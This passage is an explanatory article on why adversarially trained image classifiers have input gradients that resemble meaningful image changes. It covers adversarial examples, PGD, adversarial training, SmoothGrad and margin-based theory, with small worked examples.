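# Why adversarial training makes a classifier's input gradients look like meaningful image changes

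## Input gradients, adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class, such as "dog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple operations with millions of adjustable weights. These operations are differentiable, so we can calculate how much an output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The input gradient is the collection of these values for all the pixels. Displayed as a picture, the input gradient of an ordinarily trained network looks like noise, while that of a network trained to withstand adversarial attacks often resembles the object in the image. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this side effect, all of which use the definitions below.

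### The input gradient and its display

An image x is a list of d numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so d = 3,072. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and images usually cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528. The last layer of the network produces a score zₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(zₖ) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L = −log p(y), which is close to zero when the probability of the correct class is close to one.

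There are therefore two input gradients to keep apart. The gradient of a class score, ∇ₓzₖ, gives for each pixel the rate at which the score of class k rises as the pixel brightens. The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the error grows. For cross-entropy a short calculation connects them:

∇ₓL = Σ p(c) · (∇ₓz_c − ∇ₓz_y), summed over every wrong class c.

The loss gradient is a weighted mixture of score gradients, and the weights add up to 1 − p(y). A network that is nearly certain of the right answer can therefore have a very short loss gradient even where its score gradients are long. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, robust networks have a confidence of 60 to 70%, while standard networks often have 95% or more. The weights therefore add up to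 0.3 to 0.4 for robust networks, and often to 0.05 or less for standard ones. Both gradients take little computation, because backpropagation, which finds the derivatives for the weights during training, also gives the derivatives for the pixels when carried one step further back.

Displaying a gradient as an image requires choosing how to convert its entries to brightness, because they can be negative and have no natural range. One common method divides the entries by the largest absolute value, then shows zero as mid-grey, positive entries as lighter and negative ones as darker. Another displays absolute values, with larger ones brighter. This shows where the network is sensitive but discards the signs, which readers need to interpret the gradient as an edit to the image because they indicate whether each pixel should become lighter or darker.

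The way a gradient is rescaled for display can greatly change the picture. Suppose nearly all the entries lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and a single entry equals 0.5. Dividing by the largest entry leaves everything else within 2% of mid-grey, so the picture looks like a blank square with one bright dot. If the most extreme 1% of entries are clipped first, the same gradient fills the whole range from black to white. Scaling each picture separately also removes the gradient's length, so two gradients can produce identical pictures even if one is a hundred times longer. Side-by-side saliency maps of two networks therefore compare patterns, not how strongly each network reacts, and the comparison is fair only if both maps use the same display rule.

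### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, while a person sees no relevant difference. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stress that most networks tolerate a good deal of random noise, yet for virtually any correctly classified image, some tiny, well-chosen perturbation changes the network's answer.

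The perturbation budget ε sets the maximum size of a "tiny" perturbation. An attack searches among all perturbations δ of size at most ε for one that makes the loss as large as possible. Most papers measure size with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every pixel can change by the full ε at once, while under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

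The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, or eight and four steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, so results under the two norms are not comparable. Both norms only approximate which changes people fail to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), whose training method the rest of the field built on, uses the ℓ∞ norm and leaves better measures of perceptual similarity to later research.

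### A classifier with three pixels

The role of the gradient in an attack is easiest to see in a linear classifier small enough to work by hand. Let the image have three pixels and let the score be

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.5,

with a positive score meaning "class A" and a negative one "class B". The gradient of the score is the list of weights, w = (2, −1, 2), whatever the image. As a picture on the mid-grey rule it is white, somewhat dark, white. Take the image x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4), which belongs to class A. Its score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.2, so the classifier is right, if only just.

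Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score as far as possible using a perturbation δ of size at most ε = 0.1. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best perturbation points directly against the gradient, δ = −ε·w/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker changes every pixel by the full ε and uses only the sign of each gradient component, δ = −ε·sign(w).

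| Norm of the budget (ε = 0.1) | Worst perturbation | Drop in score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.067, +0.033, −0.067) | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | −0.1 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | −0.3 |

Both perturbations flip the classifier's answer. The score drops by ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient under ℓ2, and by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries (the ℓ1 norm, here 5) under ℓ∞. The same perturbations increase the loss. With the two-class form of cross-entropy, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the loss gradient at this image is −0.45·w = (−0.90, 0.45, −0.90), which points opposite to the score gradient and is 0.45 times as long. The ℓ∞ attack raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.85.

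The example also shows why random noise is harmless, at least in the linear case. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε in a random direction typically changes the score by ε‖w‖₂/√d. With three pixels, that is 0.17, more than half the worst case of 0.3. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is about 1/55 of the worst case, and for an ImageNet image about 1/388.

### Projected gradient descent

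In a deep network, the loss gradient depends on the image, so it changes as the attacker perturbs the image. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is exact for a linear classifier but only a rough approximation for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. It is called "descent" because increasing the loss, as the attack does, is the same as descending the negative of the loss.

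1. Start from the original image x plus a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the loss gradient g at the current image, using the correct label.
3. Take a step of size η uphill: add η·sign(g) for an ℓ∞ budget, or η·g/‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget.
4. Project back into the budget. For ℓ∞, clip every pixel to within ε of its original value. For ℓ2, shrink the whole perturbation to length ε if it has become longer. Clip the pixels to the valid brightness range as well.
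5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times and keep the final image.

On the three-pixel classifier, with ε = 0.1, η = 0.04 and starting from x, the total change to the first pixel is −0.04 after one step and −0.08 after two. The third step would take it to −0.12, but the projection returns it to −0.1, where it stays. In a real attack, the step size is a matter of judgement. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale) when training on CIFAR-10. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) mostly set the step size to 0.15 times the budget, and used twenty steps when the attacker had access to the network's gradients.

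PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum, because a network's loss can have many of them. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima. This experimental evidence does not rule out isolated maxima that PGD misses.

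### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training, in the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attack handles the inner maximisation, training handles the outer minimisation, and the procedure alternates between them. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. This might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient of the loss at an exact inner maximum gives a direction in which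 the worst-case loss falls. Neither condition holds for real networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

For the linear classifier, the inner maximum for an image of class A is the ordinary loss with the score s reduced to s − ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training of this classifier therefore favours a small gradient norm ‖w‖₁ as well as a large score.

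Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at a large budget, the network overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, and small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up predicting one class for every image. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unperturbed images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training at ℓ∞ 8/255. The adversarially trained network had 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

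Adversarial training also takes more compute than standard training, because each step of the attack requires another forward and backward pass through the network. With seven steps, training takes roughly eight times as much compute. Using fewer steps is one way to reduce this, and the four main ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD at ℓ∞ 4/255.

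Two other methods make classifiers robust without PGD. The first, *randomised smoothing*, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, has the network classify each copy, and returns the most frequent class. If that class has a probability p above one half, then provably no perturbation of ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) changes the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The input gradient of the averaged class probability is the average, over the noise, of the network's probability gradients.

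The *gradient-norm penalty* leaves the training images unperturbed and adds a term λ‖∇ₓL‖² to the loss L, where λ sets the term's weight. This penalizes steep changes in the loss around each training image. Minimizing the term requires a second differentiation, of the input gradient with respect to the weights, which is why the method's older name is double backpropagation.

### How robust the best networks are

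Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this gives an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. Researchers usually test with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, and compare results on the public leaderboard introduced in *RobustBench: A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. In late 2020, the leaderboard listed a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255. The 2017 method had 44.04% robust accuracy, slightly below the 45.8% measured with PGD alone, and the top entry had 65.87%.

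Progress since then has been slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four of the leaderboard's tracks with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at ℓ∞ 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, a gap of about 18 points. On ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, the most robust model has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, a gap of nearly 17. The two models also trail the best ordinary classifiers in clean accuracy, by 5.9 and 12.2 points. Part of that deficit is due to weaker architectures, but Bunzel still found average deficits of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet after matching each robust model to an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

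Both records belong to networks that went through an extra step after training that thins out their internal features. Without this step, the best CIFAR-10 model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy after training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. The leaderboard also doesn't cover the whole field. Its newest model dates from 2024, and its top ImageNet entries don't include a one-billion-parameter network that was trained on about a billion images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

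## What the gradients of standard and robust networks look like

The best-known pictures of this effect come from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), whose paper *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* is mainly about why robust networks lose accuracy on ordinary images. They trained standard and robust networks on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a reduced ImageNet that merges similar classes into broad animal groups such as dogs, birds and crabs. For the robust networks, they used PGD adversarial training with either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ2 budget. The pictures show the gradient of the loss. For the colour datasets, they clipped values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescaled the rest to the brightness range, with no smoothing or other processing.

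The loss gradients of the standard networks looked like noise. Those of the robust networks followed edges and other relevant parts of the object. An appendix shows the same contrast for ten randomly chosen images from each dataset. Tsipras and colleagues describe these experiments as "only exploratory" and credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with a similar observation on digits and characters, in networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient.

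The paper also includes a linear classifier that separates the digits 5 and 7. As with the three-pixel classifier, a single picture of the weights covers every input. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to ε = 0.2 kept weight on only a few strongly correlated pixels, and the sum of the absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69. Under such an attack, weight on a pixel helps only if the pixel's correlation with the label is larger than roughly ε.

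### Following the gradient for many steps

Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD on the trained networks with far larger budgets than in training, to make the changes visible.

| Dataset | Norm | Training budget | Budget for the pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Reduced ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Reduced ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

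On a 224 × 224 image, an ℓ2 budget of 40 allows a typical change of about a tenth of the brightness range per pixel value, which is easily visible. With a standard network, the changed image still looked like the original with added noise. With a robust network, it had prominent features of another class and often looked like an example of that class. Blending the original and changed images in varying proportions gave a smooth and plausible transition.

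This attack has no target class, since it only raises the loss for the correct label. It can still move the image toward one particular class, because the cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. Once most of the probability has moved to a single wrong class, the gradient is close to the direction that raises that class's score and lowers the correct class's score.

The pictures also help in judging whether the robustness is real. Some defences resist PGD only because their gradients are useless to an attacker, and a different attack breaks them. Tsipras and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks are less likely to have this flaw, because following their gradients does lead to images of other classes.

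### Robustness without adversarial training

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether the effect depends on training with PGD images by looking for it in a network made robust through randomised smoothing instead. They trained a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise, then compared its smoothed version with a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

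For each starting image, they picked a target class t and looked for the image within ℓ2 distance 40 that maximised the average score of t over noisy copies:

maximise E[z_t(x + ν)], where ν is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.5.

The search took 300 PGD steps, and each step averaged the score gradients of 20 noisy copies of the image. The smoothed network and the adversarially trained network both produced images that resembled the target class, while the standard network produced a grainy version of the starting image. The appendix shows the same result for the smoothed network with randomly chosen images and target classes. Starting from random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the target class also produced recognisable objects. These often lacked global coherence; for example, one synthesised solar dish consists of several overlapping dishes.

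Kaur and colleagues then tried σ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With a large σ, the search tended to draw a single instance of the target class, while with a small σ it scattered features of the class across the image. A larger σ makes the smoothed classifier more robust and less accurate, so here the more robust networks gave more coherent pictures. Adversarially training the smoothed classifier made little visible difference, and neither did using more than 20 noisy copies. Even a single copy per step gave only slightly less developed images. This is weaker evidence against the need for averaging than it seems, because a search that draws fresh noise at each of 300 steps averages over noise anyway.

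The robustness guarantee concerns averaged probabilities, but the search that produced the images maximised an averaged score. The authors chose the score because the cross-entropy loss of the averaged probabilities gave less convincing images. The experiment makes it unlikely that aligned gradients are peculiar to adversarial training. It gives weaker support to the broader idea that all robust classifiers have them, because it adds only one more method and the authors judged the results by eye.

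### How much robustness the effect needs

Networks adversarially trained with small perturbation budgets already have interpretable gradients, even though they are not highly robust. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) found this in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* by training networks with a range of budgets. The small-budget networks lost only a little accuracy on unperturbed images. The researchers wanted to find where an object is in an image with little or no training on marked positions, and small-budget training improved this.

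The 2018 pictures fit this finding. The ℓ∞ budget for the reduced ImageNet was 0.005, which is about 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale and a third of the usual 4/255. The budget for CIFAR-10 was 4/255, half the usual one. At that budget, the CIFAR-10 network of Tsipras and colleagues had 86.54% accuracy on unperturbed images and 57.79% under attack, compared with 92.20% and 0.08% for the standard network.

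Making a network more robust does not always make its gradients more recognisable. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with three robustness methods at many strengths. They measured how visually similar each network's input gradients were to the score of the data distribution, estimated with a diffusion model (a type of image generator). The similarity rose with the strength of the robustness term, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The networks trained with the strongest robustness terms were also inaccurate. A recognisable gradient is therefore poor evidence that a network will resist a strong attack, and an unrecognisable one could come from a network with too little robustness or too much.

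### Three phenomena under one name

These papers do not all mean the same thing by "perceptually aligned gradients". Srinivas and colleagues separate three phenomena that share the label:

- A single input gradient highlights the parts of the image that matter for the class and leaves out distracting parts. The loss gradients of Tsipras and colleagues belong here, and Ganz and colleagues use the term in this sense.
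- Repeated steps along the gradient for a class produce an image of that class, as Santurkar and colleagues showed in 2019 for adversarially trained networks. Kaur and colleagues use the term in this sense.
- Averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, a method called SmoothGrad, gives a cleaner saliency map than the gradient of the image itself.

Srinivas and colleagues use one name for all three because each concerns the gradients of a robust model. But evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. A gradient could trace a dog's outline perfectly and still be useless as an edit if its signs did not show how to turn the dog into a cat. Synthesis depends on hundreds of gradients, many of them taken at images that are no longer photographs, so its success is weak evidence of how a single gradient looks. Averaged maps often display absolute values, which removes the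 signs that an edit would need.

### SmoothGrad and the noise-averaged model

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from the noisy score gradients of standard networks and proposed a simple remedy. Add Gaussian noise to the image n times, compute the gradient of the class score for each copy, and average:

M(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓz_k(x + νᵢ), for i = 1 to n.

On Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range gave the best-looking maps. Using more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little further.

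The resulting map is the gradient of a different model. Define the noise-averaged score as z̄_k(x) = E[z_k(x + ν)]. The distribution of the noise does not depend on x, so we can differentiate inside the average:

∇ₓz̄_k(x) = ∇ₓE[z_k(x + ν)] = E[∇ₓz_k(x + ν)].

The SmoothGrad average approaches the right-hand side as n grows. Kinks in the network don't affect this, because a noisy input almost never lands exactly on one. Kaur and colleagues use the same identity to compute the steps of their search, but their network was trained on noisy images, and their σ of 0.5 is well above the level Smilkov and colleagues preferred.

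A one-pixel example shows why averaging can matter so much. Let the score be s(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The score stays within 0.01 of the line x, but its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. The derivative at any one point therefore mostly reflects the sine ripple rather than the upward trend. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.003 multiplies the ripple by e^(−4.5), or about 0.011, which keeps the derivative between 0.89 and 1.11.

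Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that real networks behave this way. As evidence, they tracked the score's derivatives with respect to one pixel along a very short path between two images that a person cannot tell apart. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal. They did not rule out that the noisy map is accurate and that scattered pixels really are central to the network's decisions. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

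A clean SmoothGrad map of a standard network describes the smoothed model, and smoothing alone limits sensitivity. Kaur and colleagues restate a lemma which implies that, for any network, the slope of a noise-averaged class probability cannot exceed about 0.4/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.8. The lemma requires outputs between 0 and 1, so it does not cover the averaged scores that SmoothGrad usually differentiates.

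Smilkov and colleagues also found that training with noise sharpened their maps, even without averaging afterwards, and that using both noise training and averaging gave the cleanest result.

### CLIP encoders, transformers and the choice of norm

More recent work finds similar behaviour outside ordinary classifiers. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that place matching images and captions close together in a shared space. It has no fixed list of classes, but we can take the gradient of the similarity between an image and a text prompt. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a search that starts from a noisy grey image and changes its pixels to match a prompt. The search produced recognisable visual concepts, including paintings and public figures, when it used adversarially fine-tuned image encoders, but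 produced adversarial noise when it used the original CLIP encoders.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) treats the interpretable gradients of robust vision models as well known and extends the test to text. It tests whether gradient-based search can recover a caption from its embedding in the shared space, and robust text encoders gave better reconstructions than standard ones on every measure. Both CLIP results concern synthesis, and neither shows that a single gradient of these encoders would look like a sensible edit.

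The evidence on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, is less direct. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured gradients across 38 classifiers, vision-language models and larger models that answer questions about images. They grouped models with different architectures together, so the group results do not separate transformers from convolutional networks.

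Tsipras and colleagues found the effect after both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. The linear case suggests that gradients should be sparser after ℓ∞ training, because it keeps the sum of the gradient's absolute entries small, which pushes many small entries to zero, whereas ℓ2 training keeps only the Euclidean length small. The paper's gradient images are a poor test of this, because its ℓ∞ budgets also allow longer perturbations than its ℓ2 budgets.

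### What side-by-side pictures cannot settle

Most of the evidence so far consists of images that the researchers looked at and described themselves, knowing which network had produced each one. Biased selection of images is a less serious problem, since Tsipras and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both included random samples, and Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images.

Display choices other than clipping can also create part of the effect. Smilkov and colleagues found that ImageNet gradients were clearer when shown as absolute values than as signed values, perhaps because the same object can be darker or lighter than its background. They also warn about the common practice of multiplying the gradient by the image. This can add a sharp edge from the photograph to the map even if the gradient has no edge there, and it always hides black pixels, which are stored as zero. The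 map will therefore resemble the image to some degree whatever the network has learned. Tsipras and colleagues did not multiply their gradients by the image, so their maps don't have this problem.

A numerical measure would make the assessment less subjective, but researchers have not agreed on one. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the slow progress in explaining the effect partly to purely qualitative criteria, and their own measure compares the gradient with a diffusion model's output. Wang and colleagues compare the gradient with the image. They keep only the sign of each value in the loss gradient, extract edges from both the resulting sign map and the photograph, and compute how well the edges overlap. A higher overlap should indicate a more robust model.

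To test this, they ranked models by edge overlap and by robustness under attack, then counted how many pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. With ten unlabelled photographs of faces or scenes, the rankings agreed on 83.72% of pairs on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement was lower, at 73.05%, for the five models that answer questions about images. Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries reduced agreement substantially, which suggests that the spatial pattern carries information about robustness. This is compatible with Aggarwal and colleagues' finding, since alignment can appear at low robustness and still increase as robustness grows.

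But the result depends on which gradient entries are kept, how much smoothing is applied, where the edge threshold is set and how the overlap is scored. Wang and colleagues searched 4,608 combinations of these settings. Using the correct ranking to choose the best combination raised agreement to 97.82%, so much of the remaining error comes from not knowing which settings to use. CLEVER, an older method that estimates robustness from how steeply a network's outputs change near an image, agreed with the correct ranking on 81.30% of pairs for the classification models, against roughly 87% for edge overlap. Much of the ranking can therefore be recovered without comparing shapes. Edge overlap also doesn't show that a gradient is a meaningful edit, because a network that responded equally to every outline in a photograph would score well too.

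## Theory: a large margin with a small gradient pulls the gradient towards the image

One explanation of the effect is geometric. An attack does more damage where the gradient is large, so adversarial training shrinks the gradient. But the gradient can't be zero everywhere, because the classifier would then give every image the same answer. In simple cases, the smallest gradient that still gives an image a high enough score is a scaled copy of that image.

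### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly the inner product of δ with the loss gradient, so L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ⟨δ, ∇ₓL(x)⟩. An attacker with a budget of ε can therefore raise the loss by about

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ⟨δ, ∇ₓL⟩ = ε‖∇ₓL‖*.

Here ‖·‖* is the dual norm, the largest inner product that a vector has with any perturbation of size one. The dual of the ℓ2 norm is the ℓ2 norm itself, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. This is why the attacks on the three-pixel classifier lowered its score by 0.1 × 3 under ℓ2 and 0.1 × 5 under ℓ∞. To first order, adversarial training minimises the average of

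L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖*,

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. The gradient-norm penalty differs mainly in squaring the length and always using ℓ2.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) bounds the error of this approximation. If the loss gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the approximation is off by at most λε²/2 for perturbations of ℓ2 length up to ε. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, perturbations can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74 under the ℓ∞ budget but only 0.5 under the ℓ2 budget, so the bound is about twelve times looser for ℓ∞.

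The approximation can also fail during training. One-step adversarial training can leave a network with no resistance to PGD, as it did for Mądry and colleagues. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when this happens, the loss surface near the training images becomes strongly curved. The gradient at an image then no longer predicts the loss a short distance away. One remedy, GradAlign, rewards agreement between the loss gradients at nearby points. Papers on this method call such agreement "gradient alignment", but it is unrelated to whether a gradient resembles an image.

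### The shortest gradient that reaches a given score

Take a linear score with no constant term, s(x) = ⟨x, g⟩, and require it to equal m at some image x. Many gradients g satisfy this. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

m = ⟨x, g⟩ ≤ ‖x‖ · ‖g‖, so ‖g‖ ≥ m/‖x‖.

The two sides are equal only when g points in the same direction as x. The shortest gradient is therefore g = (m/‖x‖²) · x.

Any other gradient that reaches the score m is this copy plus a remainder u perpendicular to x. The remainder adds nothing to the score at x, because ⟨x, u⟩ = 0, but it makes the gradient longer:

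‖g‖² = m²/‖x‖² + ‖u‖².

The distance from x to the decision boundary is m/‖g‖. Any part of the gradient g perpendicular to x brings the boundary closer, because it increases ‖g‖ without increasing m. In adversarial training, an ℓ2 attack of size ε reduces the score from m to m − ε‖g‖. For a gradient of fixed length, the score after the attack is highest when g points in the direction of x.

With two pixels we can check this by hand. Let x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and require a score of 5.

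| Gradient g | ℓ2 length | ℓ2 distance to the boundary | ℓ1 norm | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5/3, 0) | 1.67 | 3 | 1.67 | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.57 |
| (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | 4 | 1.25 | 4 |

All three gradients give the same score at x. The gradient (0.6, 0.8) is the scaled copy of the image, and it puts the boundary at distance 5, the largest possible. The gradient (5/3, 0) is the same copy plus the remainder (1.07, −0.8), which reduces the distance to 3.

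At distance 5 the nearest boundary point is (0, 0), a completely black image. The best attack on the copied gradient just fades the picture out without making x look more like another class.

The answer changes when several images share one gradient, as they do in a linear classifier. Suppose the score must be +1 for the image (3, 4) and −1 for (4, 3), an image of the other class. Only g = (−1, 1) satisfies both conditions, and it equals the first image minus the second. The boundary then runs midway between them, at a distance of 0.71 from each. With many training images, the shortest g is a weighted sum of them, with positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other, which is the standard result for support vector machines. A deep network can have a different gradient in each region of the input space, so how closely its gradient resembles a single image should depend on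 how many images share that gradient.

### Why ℓ∞ training favours sparse gradients

A different gradient, (0, 1.25), does best in the last two columns of the table, with the largest ℓ∞ distance, 4. It puts all its weight on the brightest pixel, which reaches a given score with the smallest ℓ1 norm. So the result that the gradient exactly copies the image holds for ℓ2 training but not for ℓ∞ training. A real network trained under an ℓ∞ budget can't rely on a single pixel, since one pixel's brightness doesn't distinguish dogs from trucks, but the training still pushes its gradients to be sparse.

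Gong and colleagues generalise this rule by replacing the hard limit on the perturbation δ with a function h(δ), which is subtracted from the loss the attacker maximises. To first order, training then adds the penalty h*(∇ₓL) to the loss, where h*(v) is the maximum over δ of ⟨δ, v⟩ − h(δ). A designer can therefore choose a penalty on the gradient and work out which perturbations will produce it. For example, limiting the ℓ2 size of the change within each patch of the image penalises the sum of the patches' gradient lengths. This should push the gradient to zero across whole patches instead of at single pixels.

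They tested this on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using the gradient of the correct class's probability. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0% when all entries are equally large and close to 100% when one entry dominates. Standard training gave a Gini index of 46.53%. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations gave 56.73% at ε = 0.01, 62.04% at 0.05 and 65.53% at 0.10. The patch-based version stayed between 49% and 53%, as expected from a penalty that doesn't favour sparsity within a patch.

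Sparser gradients were not always more informative. The paper also scores each map by how much more predictive power a dataset loses when the map's highest-ranked pixels are removed than when its lowest-ranked pixels are. The weakest robustness training (ε = 0.01) again gave the best score, 2.95, compared with 1.81 for standard training and 1.97 at ε = 0.10, where accuracy had fallen from 89.04% to 78.85%.

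Two of their observations fit the first-order account less well. Under the ℓ∞ budget, training with several attack steps gave less sparse maps than training with one step, but with a penalty that adds the squared ℓ2 length to the ℓ1 norm, several steps gave sparser maps. When they dropped the attack and added the gradient penalty directly to the loss, the network produced no structured maps. They plausibly attribute this to the difficulty of optimising such a penalty, but the two procedures are still not interchangeable in practice.

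A further experiment used maps of where experts looked when identifying birds, and penalised the gradient more heavily outside the areas they looked at. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the gradient and in the gaze map rose from 33.42% to 50.62%, while accuracy fell from 67.58% to 64.99%. The experiment got this result by departing from the paper's formula and reversing the perturbation for pixels that the experts had looked at. It shows that the choice of perturbation can shape the gradient, but it is not a clean test of the theory.

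### Image-gradient alignment and the distance to the boundary

The ℓ2 argument makes a prediction that can be measured, and Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, set out to test it. They define the alignment of an image with the score gradient of its predicted class i as

α(x) = |⟨x, ∇ₓzᵢ(x)⟩| / ‖∇ₓzᵢ(x)‖.

This equals the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient. Because the formula for α divides by the gradient's length, shrinking the gradient alone does not raise α. For a linear two-class score without a constant term, α equals the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, so the distances 3, 5 and 4 in the table are also the alignments of the three gradients.

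This equality fails when the classifier has a constant term. The three-pixel classifier has w = (2, −1, 2) and a constant of −1.5. At x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) the inner product is 1.7, so α = 1.7/3 = 0.57, but the score is only 0.2 and the boundary is 0.2/3 = 0.07 away. In general, we only know that the distance is at most α plus the size of the constant divided by ‖w‖, which here is 0.57 + 0.5 = 1.07.

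To carry this over to deep networks, Etmann and colleagues first need a distance they can compute. They treat each class score as linear around x and take the nearest of the resulting boundaries:

ρ̃(x) = min over j ≠ i of (zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x)) / ‖∇ₓzᵢ(x) − ∇ₓzⱼ(x)‖.

They call this the linearised robustness. It is exact if the network really is linear out to the boundary, which rarely holds.

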